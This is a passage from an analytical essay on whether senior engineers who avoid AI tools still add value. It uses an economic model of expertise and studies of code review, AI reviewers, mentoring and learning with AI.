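| Questions to the senior | 2 | 1 |
| Senior's own output | 0.76 | 0.855 |
| Workers' output with her help | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| **Team total with her help** | **10.26** | **10.355** |
| Team total without her help | 8.95 | 9.95 |
| **Gain from helping** | **1.31** | **0.405** |

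The gain from helping falls by more than two thirds, although the number of questions only halves. That is because the tool takes the easier questions, and she is less likely to know the answers to the ones that are left. Before, she could solve three of every four problems that people brought her. Now she can solve one in two. With *n* workers and an expert of knowledge *s*, the gain is

*gain from helping = n × [(s − z) − h × (1 − z) × s]*

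The first term in the brackets is the extra work each worker finishes because of her help, and the second is the work of her own she gives up. To get back to a gain of 1.31 with the AI tool in use, she would have to answer questions for about 32 people instead of 10, which would take about a third of her time. That would mean taking questions from other teams, whose systems she might know less well.

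The team would lose more if she left, because it would also lose her own work. Her marginal contribution is 2.26 units without the AI tool and 1.355 with it. If she only wrote code and never answered questions, it would be 0.95 in either case. So even when the tool answers half the questions, answering the rest makes her marginal contribution 43% larger than if she only wrote code.

But suppose her employer replaces her with someone who uses coding agents to attempt twice as many problems as she does, solves 95% of them, and can't answer anyone's questions because he is new. He contributes 1.9, which is less than her 2.26 before the workers had AI but more than her 1.355 afterwards. If agents also let the ten workers attempt twice as many problems each, they would bring her two questions again instead of one, and her contribution would rise to 1.76, close to his. None of these numbers comes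 from a real team. They show that once colleagues have AI, knowing useful answers isn't enough to make an engineer without it the better choice, and that a lot depends on how many questions remain and who can answer them.

### What the model leaves out

The most doubtful assumption is that all problems lie on one scale of difficulty, so that the senior engineer knows everything her colleagues know and more. The bank's ten-second block is easy for anyone who has heard of it, but a brilliant newcomer can't solve it. If an AI tool mainly lacks this sort of local knowledge, she may be able to answer just the questions it can't.

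This makes a large difference to the result. Suppose the tool solves half of the problems that workers get stuck on, and is equally likely to solve easy and hard ones. The experienced engineer can still answer three quarters of the questions that reach her, and the gain from helping is 0.655 instead of 0.405. If the workers also attempt twice as many problems, her marginal contribution returns to 2.26, and she is worth more than the replacement.

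In the model, people also always know when they are stuck and whom to ask. The developer in the billing example asked because the number looked odd. A less careful developer would have cut the wait to one second, seen the tests pass and never realized there was anything to ask. AI tools can make this more likely if they give a plausible but wrong explanation for the eleven seconds, because a developer who believes it has no reason to ask a colleague.

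The model also undervalues answers by ignoring that they can be reused. Once the senior has explained the bank's rule, the developer knows it and can tell the next person, and somebody can put it into a context file for the agents. In the model, the same question would take just as much of the senior's time whenever it came up. However, the model can also overstate the value of an answer, because it assumes that an unsolved problem produces nothing. A developer who gets no help often finds the answer alone an hour later, in which case the senior's answer would have saved an hour.

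### What interruptions cost the expert

A question also takes up more time than the answer does, since an engineer who stops in the middle of something difficult needs a while to get back into it. In the model, *h* has to include all of this. If a typical problem takes an eight-hour day, the example's *h* of 0.1 allows 48 minutes per question, including recovery.

That figure has a lot of room for error. With workers at 0.8, helping stays worthwhile until each question takes up about 6.3 hours of the senior's time. With workers at 0.9, the limit is about 4.2 hours, because she can answer fewer of the questions. Very few conversations take that long. But these limits hold only if the worker would otherwise fail completely. If a question takes the expert five minutes to answer and another 20 to recover from, and the developer could have found the answer in the documentation in 15 minutes, the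 team loses ten minutes. Enough of these questions could take up much of an expert's week, and they are also the kind that an AI tool answers best.

Some interruptions disrupt work less than others. Ko and colleagues cite a study in which Jan Chong and Rosanne Siino compared programmers who worked in pairs in a shared space with programmers who worked alone in cubicles. The pairs' interruptions were shorter, more relevant to the work and less disruptive. Ko and colleagues' own participants found talking face to face a pleasant and efficient way to share design knowledge, partly because they didn't waste effort writing down things that no one might ever read.

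The person asking also loses time. In the billing example, the developer waited two hours for the payments engineer, while an AI tool would have replied in seconds. That gives people a reason to try the tool even when they think a colleague would give a better answer.

### AI that advises and AI that works alone

The AI tool discussed so far only makes workers better at their jobs. Coding agents can also do the work themselves, which changes who benefits. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to Garicano's model and compares autonomous AI, which can take on work as well as give advice, with non-autonomous AI, which can only advise. In the model, a company can turn computing power into as many AI agents as it will pay for, all with the same knowledge.

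If AI can only advise, it helps the people who know least. For example, a worker who can solve a tenth of all problems alone would solve eight tenths with advice from an AI that knows how to solve that many. The worker would keep the whole benefit, because there is more computing power than anyone has a use for, so advice is free. The AI doesn't compete for this worker's job, since it can't do the work itself. It does compete with experts, whose job is to give advice, and they may end up better or worse off than they were without AI. The customer-support assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied was this kind of adviser, and the least skilled workers gained the most from it.

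If AI can work alone, the experts do best. A company can put the senior engineer in charge of agents and have her handle only the problems they can't solve. If the agents have knowledge of 0.8 and *h* is still 0.1, each agent needs her help with a fifth of its problems, so she can support 50 of them by working full time. With her help they produce 47.5 units. Renting them costs 40, because the model sets an agent's price equal to what it could produce on its own. That leaves 7.5 units for her, compared with the 0.95 she could produce alone.

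Workers who know little can lose when AI is autonomous. They compete with agents for routine work, and because the best experts now spend their time helping agents, these workers have to ask less knowledgeable people for help. But once agents know as much as the former advisers, the least knowledgeable workers also gain, because they can get good advice cheaply. People who know about as much as the AI always lose. Total output is higher with autonomous AI than with AI that can only advise.

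Experts also gain less as the AI's knowledge approaches theirs. With agents at 0.9, the senior could serve 100 of them but would have only 5 units left after paying for them. Ide and Talamàs find that if AI could solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people would lose out too. Garicano considers a case where computing power is so plentiful that AI could take on all the work. Anyone who knew less than the AI would then have nothing to add, and if it knew more than nearly everyone, people would contribute very little. Whether senior engineers are heading that way depends on how much of their knowledge remains unavailable to the AI, which the model can't represent because it puts all knowledge on a single scale.

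Late-2026 coding agents work alone much of the time, which puts software closer to the case that favours experts. But in the model, experts earn that premium by solving problems the agents can't solve, which is hard for an expert who doesn't use agents. She could still earn part of it if colleagues who run agents brought her those problems, but the time they spent describing each problem and carrying the answer back would reduce the gain.

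### Questions that now go to AI

Engineers seem to be taking many of their questions to AI. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about their use of its model Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. Several interviewees said Claude was now the first place they went with questions that used to go to colleagues. One estimated that 80 to 90% of their questions went to Claude. Another said Claude had cut their dependence on the team by 80%, but called the remaining 20% "crucial" and still took it to colleagues.

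The number of questions colleagues received may have fallen by less than 80 or 90%, because the first of these employees also reported asking far more questions than before. If someone used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks 40, with 85% going to Claude, colleagues still get six. If the total has risen to 70, they get slightly more than they used to. We can't tell from the interviews which is closer to the truth. About half of the interviewees reported no change in how their team worked together, and one of them was still meeting colleagues to share background and choose directions. Others said they now worked with Claude far more than with any colleague.

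Anthropic is also an unusual company to study because it makes the tool and its staff had early access to it. Their answers were not anonymous, so they may have been kinder to Claude than they would have been in private. Of the 132 responses, 68 came from posts in the company's chat channels, where enthusiasts and critics were probably the most likely to reply. The other 64 came from direct messages to 207 people on 20 teams. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond. The percentages about questions are two people's estimates, not averages.

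The survey also predates much more capable agents. The best models available to those employees were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The LeadDev essay of July 2026 described the same habit of asking the model first as common among engineers, but did not measure it. The share of questions going to AI has probably risen, but it is harder to say by how much, or whether colleagues are getting fewer questions as a result.

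The interviews give some idea of which questions are left for colleagues. One employee described a lot of background about the team's code that Claude wouldn't have by default, and often found it quicker to do a task than to explain all of this. That fits the version of the model in which AI takes away general questions and leaves local ones. It also suggests that each remaining question is worth more to the person asking. One employee was glad to no longer feel bad about taking up a colleague's time. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but thought they were getting better answers and learning faster.

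A senior engineer can answer the remaining questions without using AI, because her knowledge of the bank doesn't depend on any tool. But she may need longer for each one. Colleagues who have already asked an agent will often bring its explanation and want to know whether it is right, and an engineer who has never worked with agents has less practice at spotting their mistakes. If this doubled the time she spent on each question, the gain from helping in the worked case would fall from 0.405 to 0.31.

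## Catching design problems before they are built

Colleagues can only ask an experienced engineer the questions that occur to them. Reviews partly make up for this, because a reviewer reading a plan or a finished change may see a problem its author had no reason to suspect.

### One change, two chances to stop it

Suppose an online shop numbers its orders 1, 2, 3 and so on. It is about to open a second data centre, and the orders team wants both centres to accept orders without first coordinating on the next number. An engineer on the team proposes giving each order a random number from a huge range instead.

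The finance team sends invoices with a program that runs every night. The program stores the highest order number it has handled and picks up every order with a higher one. Finance wrote it years ago without telling the orders team, and nobody promised that later orders would have higher numbers.

In a design review, the engineer presents a one-page plan, and colleagues ask what problem it solves, what else would solve it, who it will affect and how hard it would be to undo. Anyone who knows that finance finds new orders by number can point out the fault in one sentence, without reading any code. The two teams can then agree, before anyone starts building, that finance will use the time of each order instead. Group A did this kind of review in Naur's compiler case when it turned down group B's patches.

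Code review, in which a colleague reads the finished change, catches mistakes in details that a one-page plan leaves out. The reviewer can check whether the database has room for the longer numbers and what happens if two orders get the same number. But the finance program is in another repository, and nothing in the change refers to it. A reviewer who happens to know about it can still object, but by then the author has spent four days on the work and will be tempted to patch the problem instead of rethinking the plan.

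If nobody objects, the change passes all its tests, because the orders team only tests its own system. The first night also looks normal. The last of the old numbers was around four million and almost every random number is far higher, so the finance program picks up nearly all the new orders. It then stores the highest of that day's random numbers. If the shop takes 1,000 orders a day, each order on the second day has a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding that number, so the program invoices about one order and skips the rest without reporting an error. By the time somebody notices, customers have the random numbers on their receipts, and the shop can't easily go back to the old numbering.

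### What code review did before coding agents

Researchers at Microsoft studied code review in the 2010s, when people still wrote and reviewed nearly all code. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers, and sorted hundreds of review comments by subject. People said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but the reviews were less about defects than they expected. Reviews also spread knowledge, kept teams aware of each other's changes and produced alternative solutions, and some comments taught less experienced engineers.

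Design reviews are meant to produce alternative solutions, but when one comes up in code review, the author has already built something else.

In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), Bosu, Greiler and Bird interviewed developers about what makes a review comment useful, then built a program to separate useful comments from useless ones and ran it on 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects. The share of useful comments rose steeply during a reviewer's first year at the company and then levelled off. Familiarity with the code also mattered. In other Microsoft figures from the period, developers found only about a third of the comments on their changes useful when the reviewer had never dealt with that part of the code before, although reviewers learned quickly.

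On this evidence, a reviewer needs to know the code, and a year or so may be enough to learn it. That counts somewhat against the idea that an engineer is a much better reviewer in her fifteenth year than in her third. But these figures weight every useful comment equally, so a better variable name counts as much as a warning about the finance program, and they don't show who makes the rare comments that save a month of work.

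### Does a late fix cost more?

The usual argument for early review is that errors cost more to fix the later they are found. The American software engineer Barry Boehm made this case in 1976 and again in a 1981 book. One wrong sentence in a description of what customers need can lead to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of user manuals, all of which someone then has to change. Boehm drew on large projects of the 1970s at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs. In his best-known chart, fixing an error late in such a project costs about 100 times as much as fixing it at the start. The increase is much smaller for small projects.

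Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found that the belief that issues get harder to resolve the longer they are left was popular but poorly supported. Nearly every text they traced led back to Boehm's book or related work, and the original data were no longer available to check. A 2004 report on NASA projects had listed nine sets of figures as studies of the effect, but only Boehm's came from real projects, and several of the others were made-up examples.

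They then looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method in which engineers log their working time to the minute and record when each error arose and when they removed it. If Boehm's figures applied generally, early errors that survived until the final tests should have taken many times longer to fix.

| Median minutes to find and fix an error | In the first review | In integration testing | In system testing |
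|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Error in the design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Error in the code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Requirements errors took about two and a half times as long to fix in integration testing, when engineers first run the parts together, but fix times varied so much that this could have been chance. The only statistically significant difference was for errors from the planning stage, which took 24 minutes to fix in tests of single components, compared with 8 minutes in the first review.

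This is good evidence against a general law, but these projects were unlikely to contain design faults that take a long time to fix. The typical project lasted about two months and had six or seven people. The method encourages teams to remove errors early, and these teams removed 44% of their errors before coding began. Most of the fixes were also quick. Of the requirements errors that teams found in system testing, nine in ten took about two hours or less to fix. Changing how a whole company numbers its orders would take far longer.

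The logs also stop before customers receive the software. Shaw describes what can happen afterwards, using the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that sent out a faulty configuration file in July 2024 and crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. The company found the flaw within hours and distributed a repair. The file was easy to fix, but people had to restart many of the machines by hand. Estimates put the damage at more than five billion dollars, and nearly all of it came from crashes the file had already caused.

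Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may still occur in very large systems and in basic architecture, the early decisions that the rest of the design depends on. Even there it may be modest. In a million-line missile defence system they cite, design changes took about twice as much effort as changes made during coding and testing.

What remains is a case for reviewing some decisions early, and a team can put rough numbers on it. An early review is worth holding when

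*chance of catching a fault × (cost of fixing it later − cost of fixing it now) > time the review takes*

Suppose five people meet for an hour, using five hours of work in total. If the faults they catch would each add two hours of work later, they need to catch at least three per meeting to save time overall. If a fault would add 30 working days, or 240 hours, catching one in every 48 meetings is enough to make up for the time spent meeting.

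Coding agents make code faster to rewrite, which lowers the value of catching a bad design early. In the hypothetical comparison of two engineers, six days of the pairing engineer's 15-day total came from the chance of stopping a design that would take 30 days to redo. If agents cut that rework to 10 days, the chance is worth only two days, and her total falls to 11, below the 13 of the colleague who mostly codes.

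Some teams already plan on this basis. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for the coding agent Claude Code, writes that her team has moved from design documents towards prototypes and discussions in pull requests. This makes sense for a feature that colleagues can try and the team can drop the next day. A prototype would not have helped the shop much, because the random order numbers would have worked in it. Agents can rewrite the numbering code in minutes, but they can't recall receipts or make customers pay promptly for last month's orders. So early review keeps most of its value for decisions that affect more than the team's own code.

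### Reviewing twice as many changes

Agents have also multiplied the changes that reach code review. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their monthly pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

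| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

AI use doesn't clearly account for the whole doubling. After developers took up the tools, their output rose to about 1.5 times its earlier level, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. The rest of the rise happened for everyone at the same time, and the data can't show how much of it was due to AI. Taking up AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which could be chance.

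The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were submitting them, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. Together, the shares and totals imply that people commented on roughly two thirds more pull requests than before, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

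The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they say they can't rule out other harm to quality, because their measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain. The measures would probably also miss the problem with the order numbers, because with random numbers already on receipts, the shop would have to repair the finance program rather than undo the original change.

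The flat figures might also mean that much of the lost human review was preventing few failures, which would fit what Bacchelli and Bird saw. An approval without a comment may follow a careful reading or just a click. Telling these apart would require tracing the company's later failures to the changes that caused them and checking who had read those changes.

Open-source projects show a milder decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI repositories from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and this share held steady from early 2024. For pull requests with traces of AI, it was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the count is weighted by contributor, which suggests a few very active people cause most of it. For contributors who run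 fleets of agents, the share was below 30%, down from about 50% in early 2024.

### How AI reviewers compare with people

The company's shift matters because AI reviewers and people mostly notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared the improvements that people suggested in 447 comments on 179 pull requests with ChatGPT's reviews of the same changes. ChatGPT made only 10% of the suggestions that people had made. It also raised many points that they had not, and about 40% of these were meaningful. A team that replaces one kind of reviewer with the other therefore gains some useful suggestions but loses others.

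Developers also adopt a far smaller share of code review suggestions from AI agents than from human reviewers, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026). They adopted 16.6% of the agents' code suggestions, and those made the code longer and more complex. This doesn't prove that the rejected suggestions were wrong, since it is easier to ignore a machine than a colleague.

Reviewers can also use AI as an assistant. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which developers wrote 72 reviews of programs with planted faults, some of them starting from an automated review. Those who did found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones. They focused on the places the AI had flagged and saved no time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta in which reviewers saw AI-written fixes for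 the problems they had raised. Their reviews took 5.5% longer because they felt responsible for checking the fixes too. The delay disappeared when Meta showed the fixes only to the code's authors.

Both experiments date from 2024. At least then, reviewers working without AI were at no clear disadvantage in finding serious faults.

Newer models did better, but they still missed most of the defects in one demanding test. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) collected 174 pull requests from open-source projects, each of which had introduced a defect that the project later fixed. The two best systems, which had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini criticise and revise their own reviews, each found about a third of the defects and nearly half of the most severe ones. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool from Google, found only 8.1% of the defects, although 78% of its comments were useful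 in some way. A team that judged the tool by how sensible its comments sounded would greatly overestimate how many defects it catches.

A third is a better result than it sounds, because the projects had accepted all of these pull requests and any people who reviewed them had let the defects through. But Pereira and colleagues had first removed defects that nobody could infer from the code change itself, which would have excluded the order-number fault.

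AI review tools' scores also depend heavily on the test. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites one benchmark in which single tools found 20 to 32% of known problems in code, and another in which the strongest tool found 73 to 77%. In the paper's own experiment on context files, three AI reviewers with access to the whole repository raised only 1.3%, 3.2% and 3.9% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised and the researchers had confirmed.

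The AI reviewers did best on outdated instructions, where they found 6 to 7% of the problems. They could check an instruction against the code to see if it still held. They had no similar way to check whether an instruction was good or whether the file left out something important, because that depends on what the developers know. Models may simply get little training on this kind of review, in which case the scores could rise quickly.

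None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which probably find more of the faults that are visible in code. But better reasoning won't let a model take into account a finance program it can't access.

### Who has to approve a change

Fung's team at Anthropic divides the work between Claude and people according to the expertise each change needs. Claude checks style, catches bugs and adds tests. Lawyers judge legal risk, security specialists review code that sets the system's trust boundaries, and product managers and designers judge whether a feature is any good. Fung expects the division to shift as models improve. Her account, like Anthropic's survey of its own staff, comes from the company that makes Claude.

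A company could instead require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted work. In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported on an internal Amazon email about a meeting to discuss new safeguards. One safeguard would require a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays the report and Amazon's reply that it has no such requirement. Amazon also said in a public statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools were false.

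Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) cites the Financial Times, which had seen two versions of a document for the meeting. The first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. Managers may well have considered a rule about senior approval, but there is no confirmation that Amazon adopted one.

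Amazon has confirmed a narrower measure, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which it introduced after an incident in its cloud division in December 2025. A peer doesn't have to be senior, and the company presents the measure as a guard against badly set access rights, which can cause trouble with any tool. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes another measure, based on internal documents that several outlets reported. For 90 days, Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. That approach sorts changes by how much damage they could do, regardless of whether a person or an AI tool wrote them.

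Requiring senior approval for every change would take a lot of senior engineers' time. Suppose one engineer in five is senior, and the others each submit 44 pull requests a month, as at the company that He and colleagues studied. Each senior engineer would have to approve 176 a month, or about eight per working day. At 15 minutes each, this would take two hours a day, and under that pressure they would probably approve many without comment. The company instead began letting some changes through with an AI review and automatic approval.

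*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that agents can replace human review of pull requests. According to the paper, reviewers mostly comment on style and surface defects, and teams should protect a system's architecture through design documents, decision records and separate architecture reviews. Agents would pass a change to a person when they judged it uncertain or risky.

The order-number example partly supports this proposal, since design review was the better place to catch the fault and most code reviewers would have missed it. But an agent would have had no reason to judge the change risky, because everything it could see looked correct. The proposal also relies on teams holding design reviews. If a team replaces its design documents with prototypes, as Fung's largely has, and also hands its code reviews to agents, there may be no point at which someone who knows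 about finance hears of the plan.

### What an AI reviewer would need to know

The same change could contain several faults, and they differ in where a reviewer would have to look.

| Possible fault in the new order numbers | Where the evidence is | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Two orders can receive the same number | The change itself | The change |
| A page in the orders system sorts by number | Elsewhere in the same repository | A search of the repository |
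| The finance program relies on rising numbers | Another team's repository | Access to it and a reason to look |
| An analyst's spreadsheet relies on them too | One person's computer | To have worked with the analyst |
| The company may cancel the second data centre | A conversation among managers | To have heard about it |

Current AI reviewers can catch faults like the first two, though not reliably. They can also recognise many common security problems, such as personal data in logs or programs with more access than they need. In tests by Pereira and colleagues, GPT-5.2 found 12.8% of compatibility defects on a single pass, and 43.6% after it criticised and revised its own review. There were few of these defects, and all could be inferred from the code, but the gain suggests that a second look finds visible faults that the first missed.

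The finance program is a borderline case. An agent that can search every repository in the company might find it in seconds, and more reliably than a person who has to remember it. So a company that gives AI reviewers wider access can routinely check for some of the problems its senior engineers catch. It may have good reasons to limit that access, since finance code can reveal salaries or bank details.

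A reviewer can catch the last two faults only if she has learned about them from the right people. An engineer who never uses AI can supply that knowledge as well as anyone, if she is in the design review and the plan is clear enough for her to spot the danger. Once she mentions the spreadsheet, a colleague can add it to the context file, and an AI reviewer can flag it the next time someone changes the order numbers. To keep catching faults that the AI reviewers miss, she has to keep learning things that nobody has written down, which takes regular contact with finance and the other teams whose work depends on hers.

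## Teaching less experienced engineers, and what it costs

A reviewer who mentions that finance finds new orders by number prevents one mistake. If she also explains what made her think of finance, the engineer who proposed the change may catch the next such mistake without her. Teaching like this can raise a colleague's output for years, but the teacher immediately gets less of her own work done.

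In an invented example, a senior engineer spends two days a month for a year teaching a new colleague, or 24 days in total. Afterwards, the colleague completes an extra day and a half of work each month.

*months to break even = days spent teaching ÷ extra days of work per month*

The team recovers its 24 days within 16 months after the teaching ends. But if the colleague would have learned half as much from an AI tool anyway, the senior's teaching adds only three quarters of a day a month, and the team needs 32 months to break even.

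### What happened when a retailer closed its offices

The best measurements of this trade-off come from a Fortune 500 online retailer. In the 2026 version of *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais followed its software engineers from 2019 to 2024. They couldn't watch people teach, so they measured teaching through the comments engineers wrote in code review. Typically two colleagues reviewed each change, one from the author's team and one from outside it. In 70% of reviews the reviewer had been at the company longer than the author, and one manager said senior staff were asked to explain the reasoning behind their suggestions.

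About half of the engineers at headquarters were on co-located teams, whose members all sat in one building. Another third were on teams split between two headquarters buildings, ten minutes' walk apart, and the rest had teammates who worked remotely or on other campuses. Comparing these teams directly could mislead, because they did somewhat different work. For example, engineers who built internal tools were much more likely to be on split teams.

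A better comparison became possible in 2020, when the company closed its offices because of the pandemic. People who had sat together lost that contact, while teams that were already split lost much less. If sitting together had produced extra feedback, the gap in feedback between the two groups should have narrowed once everyone was at home.

The data run from August 2019 to December 2020 and cover 1,055 engineers, 637 on co-located teams and 418 on split ones. They made 29,809 changes to the company's main code and received 174,014 comments. While the offices were open, engineers on co-located teams got 23.9% more comments per change than those on split teams, close to the 22% reported in the paper's 2023 version. After the offices closed, the difference was 7.1%. Comparing each engineer with their own earlier record, Emanuel and colleagues estimate that losing proximity reduced feedback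 by 1.47 comments per change, or 18.3%.

Comments from outside the team showed no such drop, which makes it less likely that co-located teams simply had work that needed more discussion before the pandemic. The lost comments were also better than average. Outside engineers rated a sample of 5,377 comments, and a program trained on their ratings estimated that helpful comments fell by 23%.

The engineers with the most to learn lost the most feedback. Those under 29 lost about 2.5 comments per change, while the loss among older engineers was too small to distinguish from chance. Women lost 3.7 comments per change and men lost 1.0, partly because women asked fewer people for feedback when they couldn't ask in person.

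Engineers whose teammates were a ten-minute walk away got no more feedback than those whose teammates were in other states. Having even one distant teammate reduced feedback between people who still sat together by 14.5%, probably because the whole team then held its meetings by video. So how much an engineer teaches depends partly on where her teammates sit, which she may not control.

### What the juniors gained and the seniors gave up

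The code quality data start in December 2020, so these figures come from the return to the office. The company called for two days a week in the office in 2022 and three in 2023. By then it had a single headquarters building, and the researchers compared engineers whose whole team worked there with those who had some teammates elsewhere.

Under the two-day rule, engineers came in 0.6 days a week on average, and code quality was similar on both kinds of team. Under the three-day rule, they came in 1.9 days. Engineers on co-located teams then became 2.2 percentage points less likely to add files that were deleted within six months, which happened in 15% of all changes. They also became 1.4 points less likely to introduce a bug so serious that colleagues immediately undid the whole change, which happened in 3.5%. Less experienced engineers accounted for most of the improvement. Those under 29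 were 4.6 points less likely to add files that were soon deleted, while older engineers did about equally well on both kinds of team.

Some of the benefit seems to have lasted. While everyone was working from home, engineers who had previously been on co-located teams were 3.1 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those who had not. The longer they had spent on such a team, the better their code was. This evidence is weaker because engineers were not randomly assigned to those teams, but much of the difference remained between engineers who were now on the same team.

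Experienced engineers on co-located teams got less of their own work done. Before the closures, they wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the main code than those on split teams. A program is one change submitted for review, and the average engineer wrote only about two a month. The gap disappeared when the offices closed. Under the three-day rule, engineers on co-located teams wrote 0.91 fewer programs a month across all of the company's code, a drop of 11.7%, and the drop was again among the experienced engineers.

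This is the clearest causal evidence that helping colleagues lowers the helper's visible output. The engineers did not choose when the offices closed, and the experienced ones wrote relatively more code when separated from their teammates and relatively less when reunited with them. Noise in the open-plan office probably doesn't explain this, because newer engineers sat in the same rooms and wrote as much code on co-located teams as on split ones, though help from colleagues could have offset the distraction. When the researchers presented their findings at the company, one senior engineer called the findings "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home but worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

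An "experienced" engineer in this study is anyone with at least sixteen months at the company, far less than most people mean by a senior engineer. The study varied how close people sat, not how senior they were or whether they used AI, so it doesn't measure what a team would lose by replacing a fifteen-year veteran with someone in their third year, or whether mentors who use AI teach better. It does show experienced engineers teaching successfully in 2019, before coding agents existed. It's unclear whether the bugs avoided were worth the programs not written, because nobody valued both in the same terms.

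The company also lost some of the benefit of teaching when engineers left. During the closures, 1.2% of engineers from co-located teams left for better jobs each month, compared with 0.9% from split teams. In the invented example, a colleague who left ten months after the teaching ended would have made up for only 15 of the 24 days. While the offices were closed, fewer than a third of the company's new engineers were under 29, compared with more than half before the closures and after the return. The company may have been hiring experienced engineers because it could no longer train junior ones, although the mix of applicants could also have changed.

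### What juniors take to AI and what they take to people

AI may now provide some of the help that the retailer's juniors got from colleagues. Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, studied this with ten senior and ten junior engineers in the summer of 2025. The seniors had at least five years of full-time experience and the juniors had at most one.

The researchers first drew out tacit knowledge from five of the seniors. Each senior broke a familiar job, such as tracking down a fault, into steps. For each step, they described the difficult judgments and what could go wrong if AI made them. The researchers turned these accounts into possible exercises, which the seniors rated and corrected. The winning exercise was based on a kind of fault one senior had met at work, where a web page gets stuck in an endless loop without showing an error.

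The ten juniors then had 30 minutes to repair an unfamiliar web application with three faults, using the coding agent Cursor. Five fixed all three, four fixed one or two, and one fixed none. That junior was unfamiliar with the programming language and had asked the AI about concepts instead of letting it do the work. Another fixed two faults in seven minutes. Afterwards, five rated their understanding of the code at two out of five, and six were less confident than before that they could code without AI.

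Finally, the other five seniors each reviewed the work of two juniors, including everything the juniors had typed to the agent. They had only about 12 minutes per junior but still noticed useful things. One saw that a junior had kept prompting without reading the replies. Three of the five urged juniors to use search tools, debuggers and logs instead of relying on AI alone. An engineer who never uses AI could give that advice, but would be less able to explain how to describe a bug to an agent or when to let it edit the code. One senior thought some of his peers were worse at steering AI than juniors who had started their careers with it.

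In interviews, the juniors said they asked AI about things that needed little background, such as what a function does or how some piece of finance works. AI was always available, and their seniors were often busy. They went to people for complicated design questions, company-specific knowledge, and the reasons behind decisions. One said AI couldn't supply a reason that was "sitting in someone's head". AI tools trained on the company's sparse documentation sometimes misled another junior, even when the tools cited sources.

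The seniors also described AI as a good fallback when no mentor was free, but one had noticed that the juniors who still came to him now routinely said something didn't work without offering any theory of why. If that is common, mentors now have to teach people to form a theory before they can help them test it.

The study included only 20people, recruited through LinkedIn and personal contacts, so it can show what such engineers do but not how common it is. Feng and colleagues also didn't test what the juniors learned. Agents have improved a lot since then and can probably answer more of the design questions.

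### Does AI teach well?

Juniors could ask colleagues less and still learn more, if AI is a good enough teacher. The senior engineer at Anthropic who missed their questions took this view, and thought they were learning faster. Some of the other employees Anthropic interviewed worried about losing what people learn by accident. Engineers who track down a hard fault by hand read a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant, but they understand the system better afterwards. With Claude, they often go straight to the problem and skip that reading.

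There is good experimental evidence that AI can help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI, then tested everyone without it. Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. Most of those who used AI had it explain things. Students who had it write their essay had lost their advantage in essay quality by the following week.

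Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found the opposite in programming. They recruited 52 software engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes to write two small features with Trio. Half had an AI chat assistant that could see their code and would write the complete solution if asked. All then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on reading Trio code, finding faults in it and explaining the ideas behind it.

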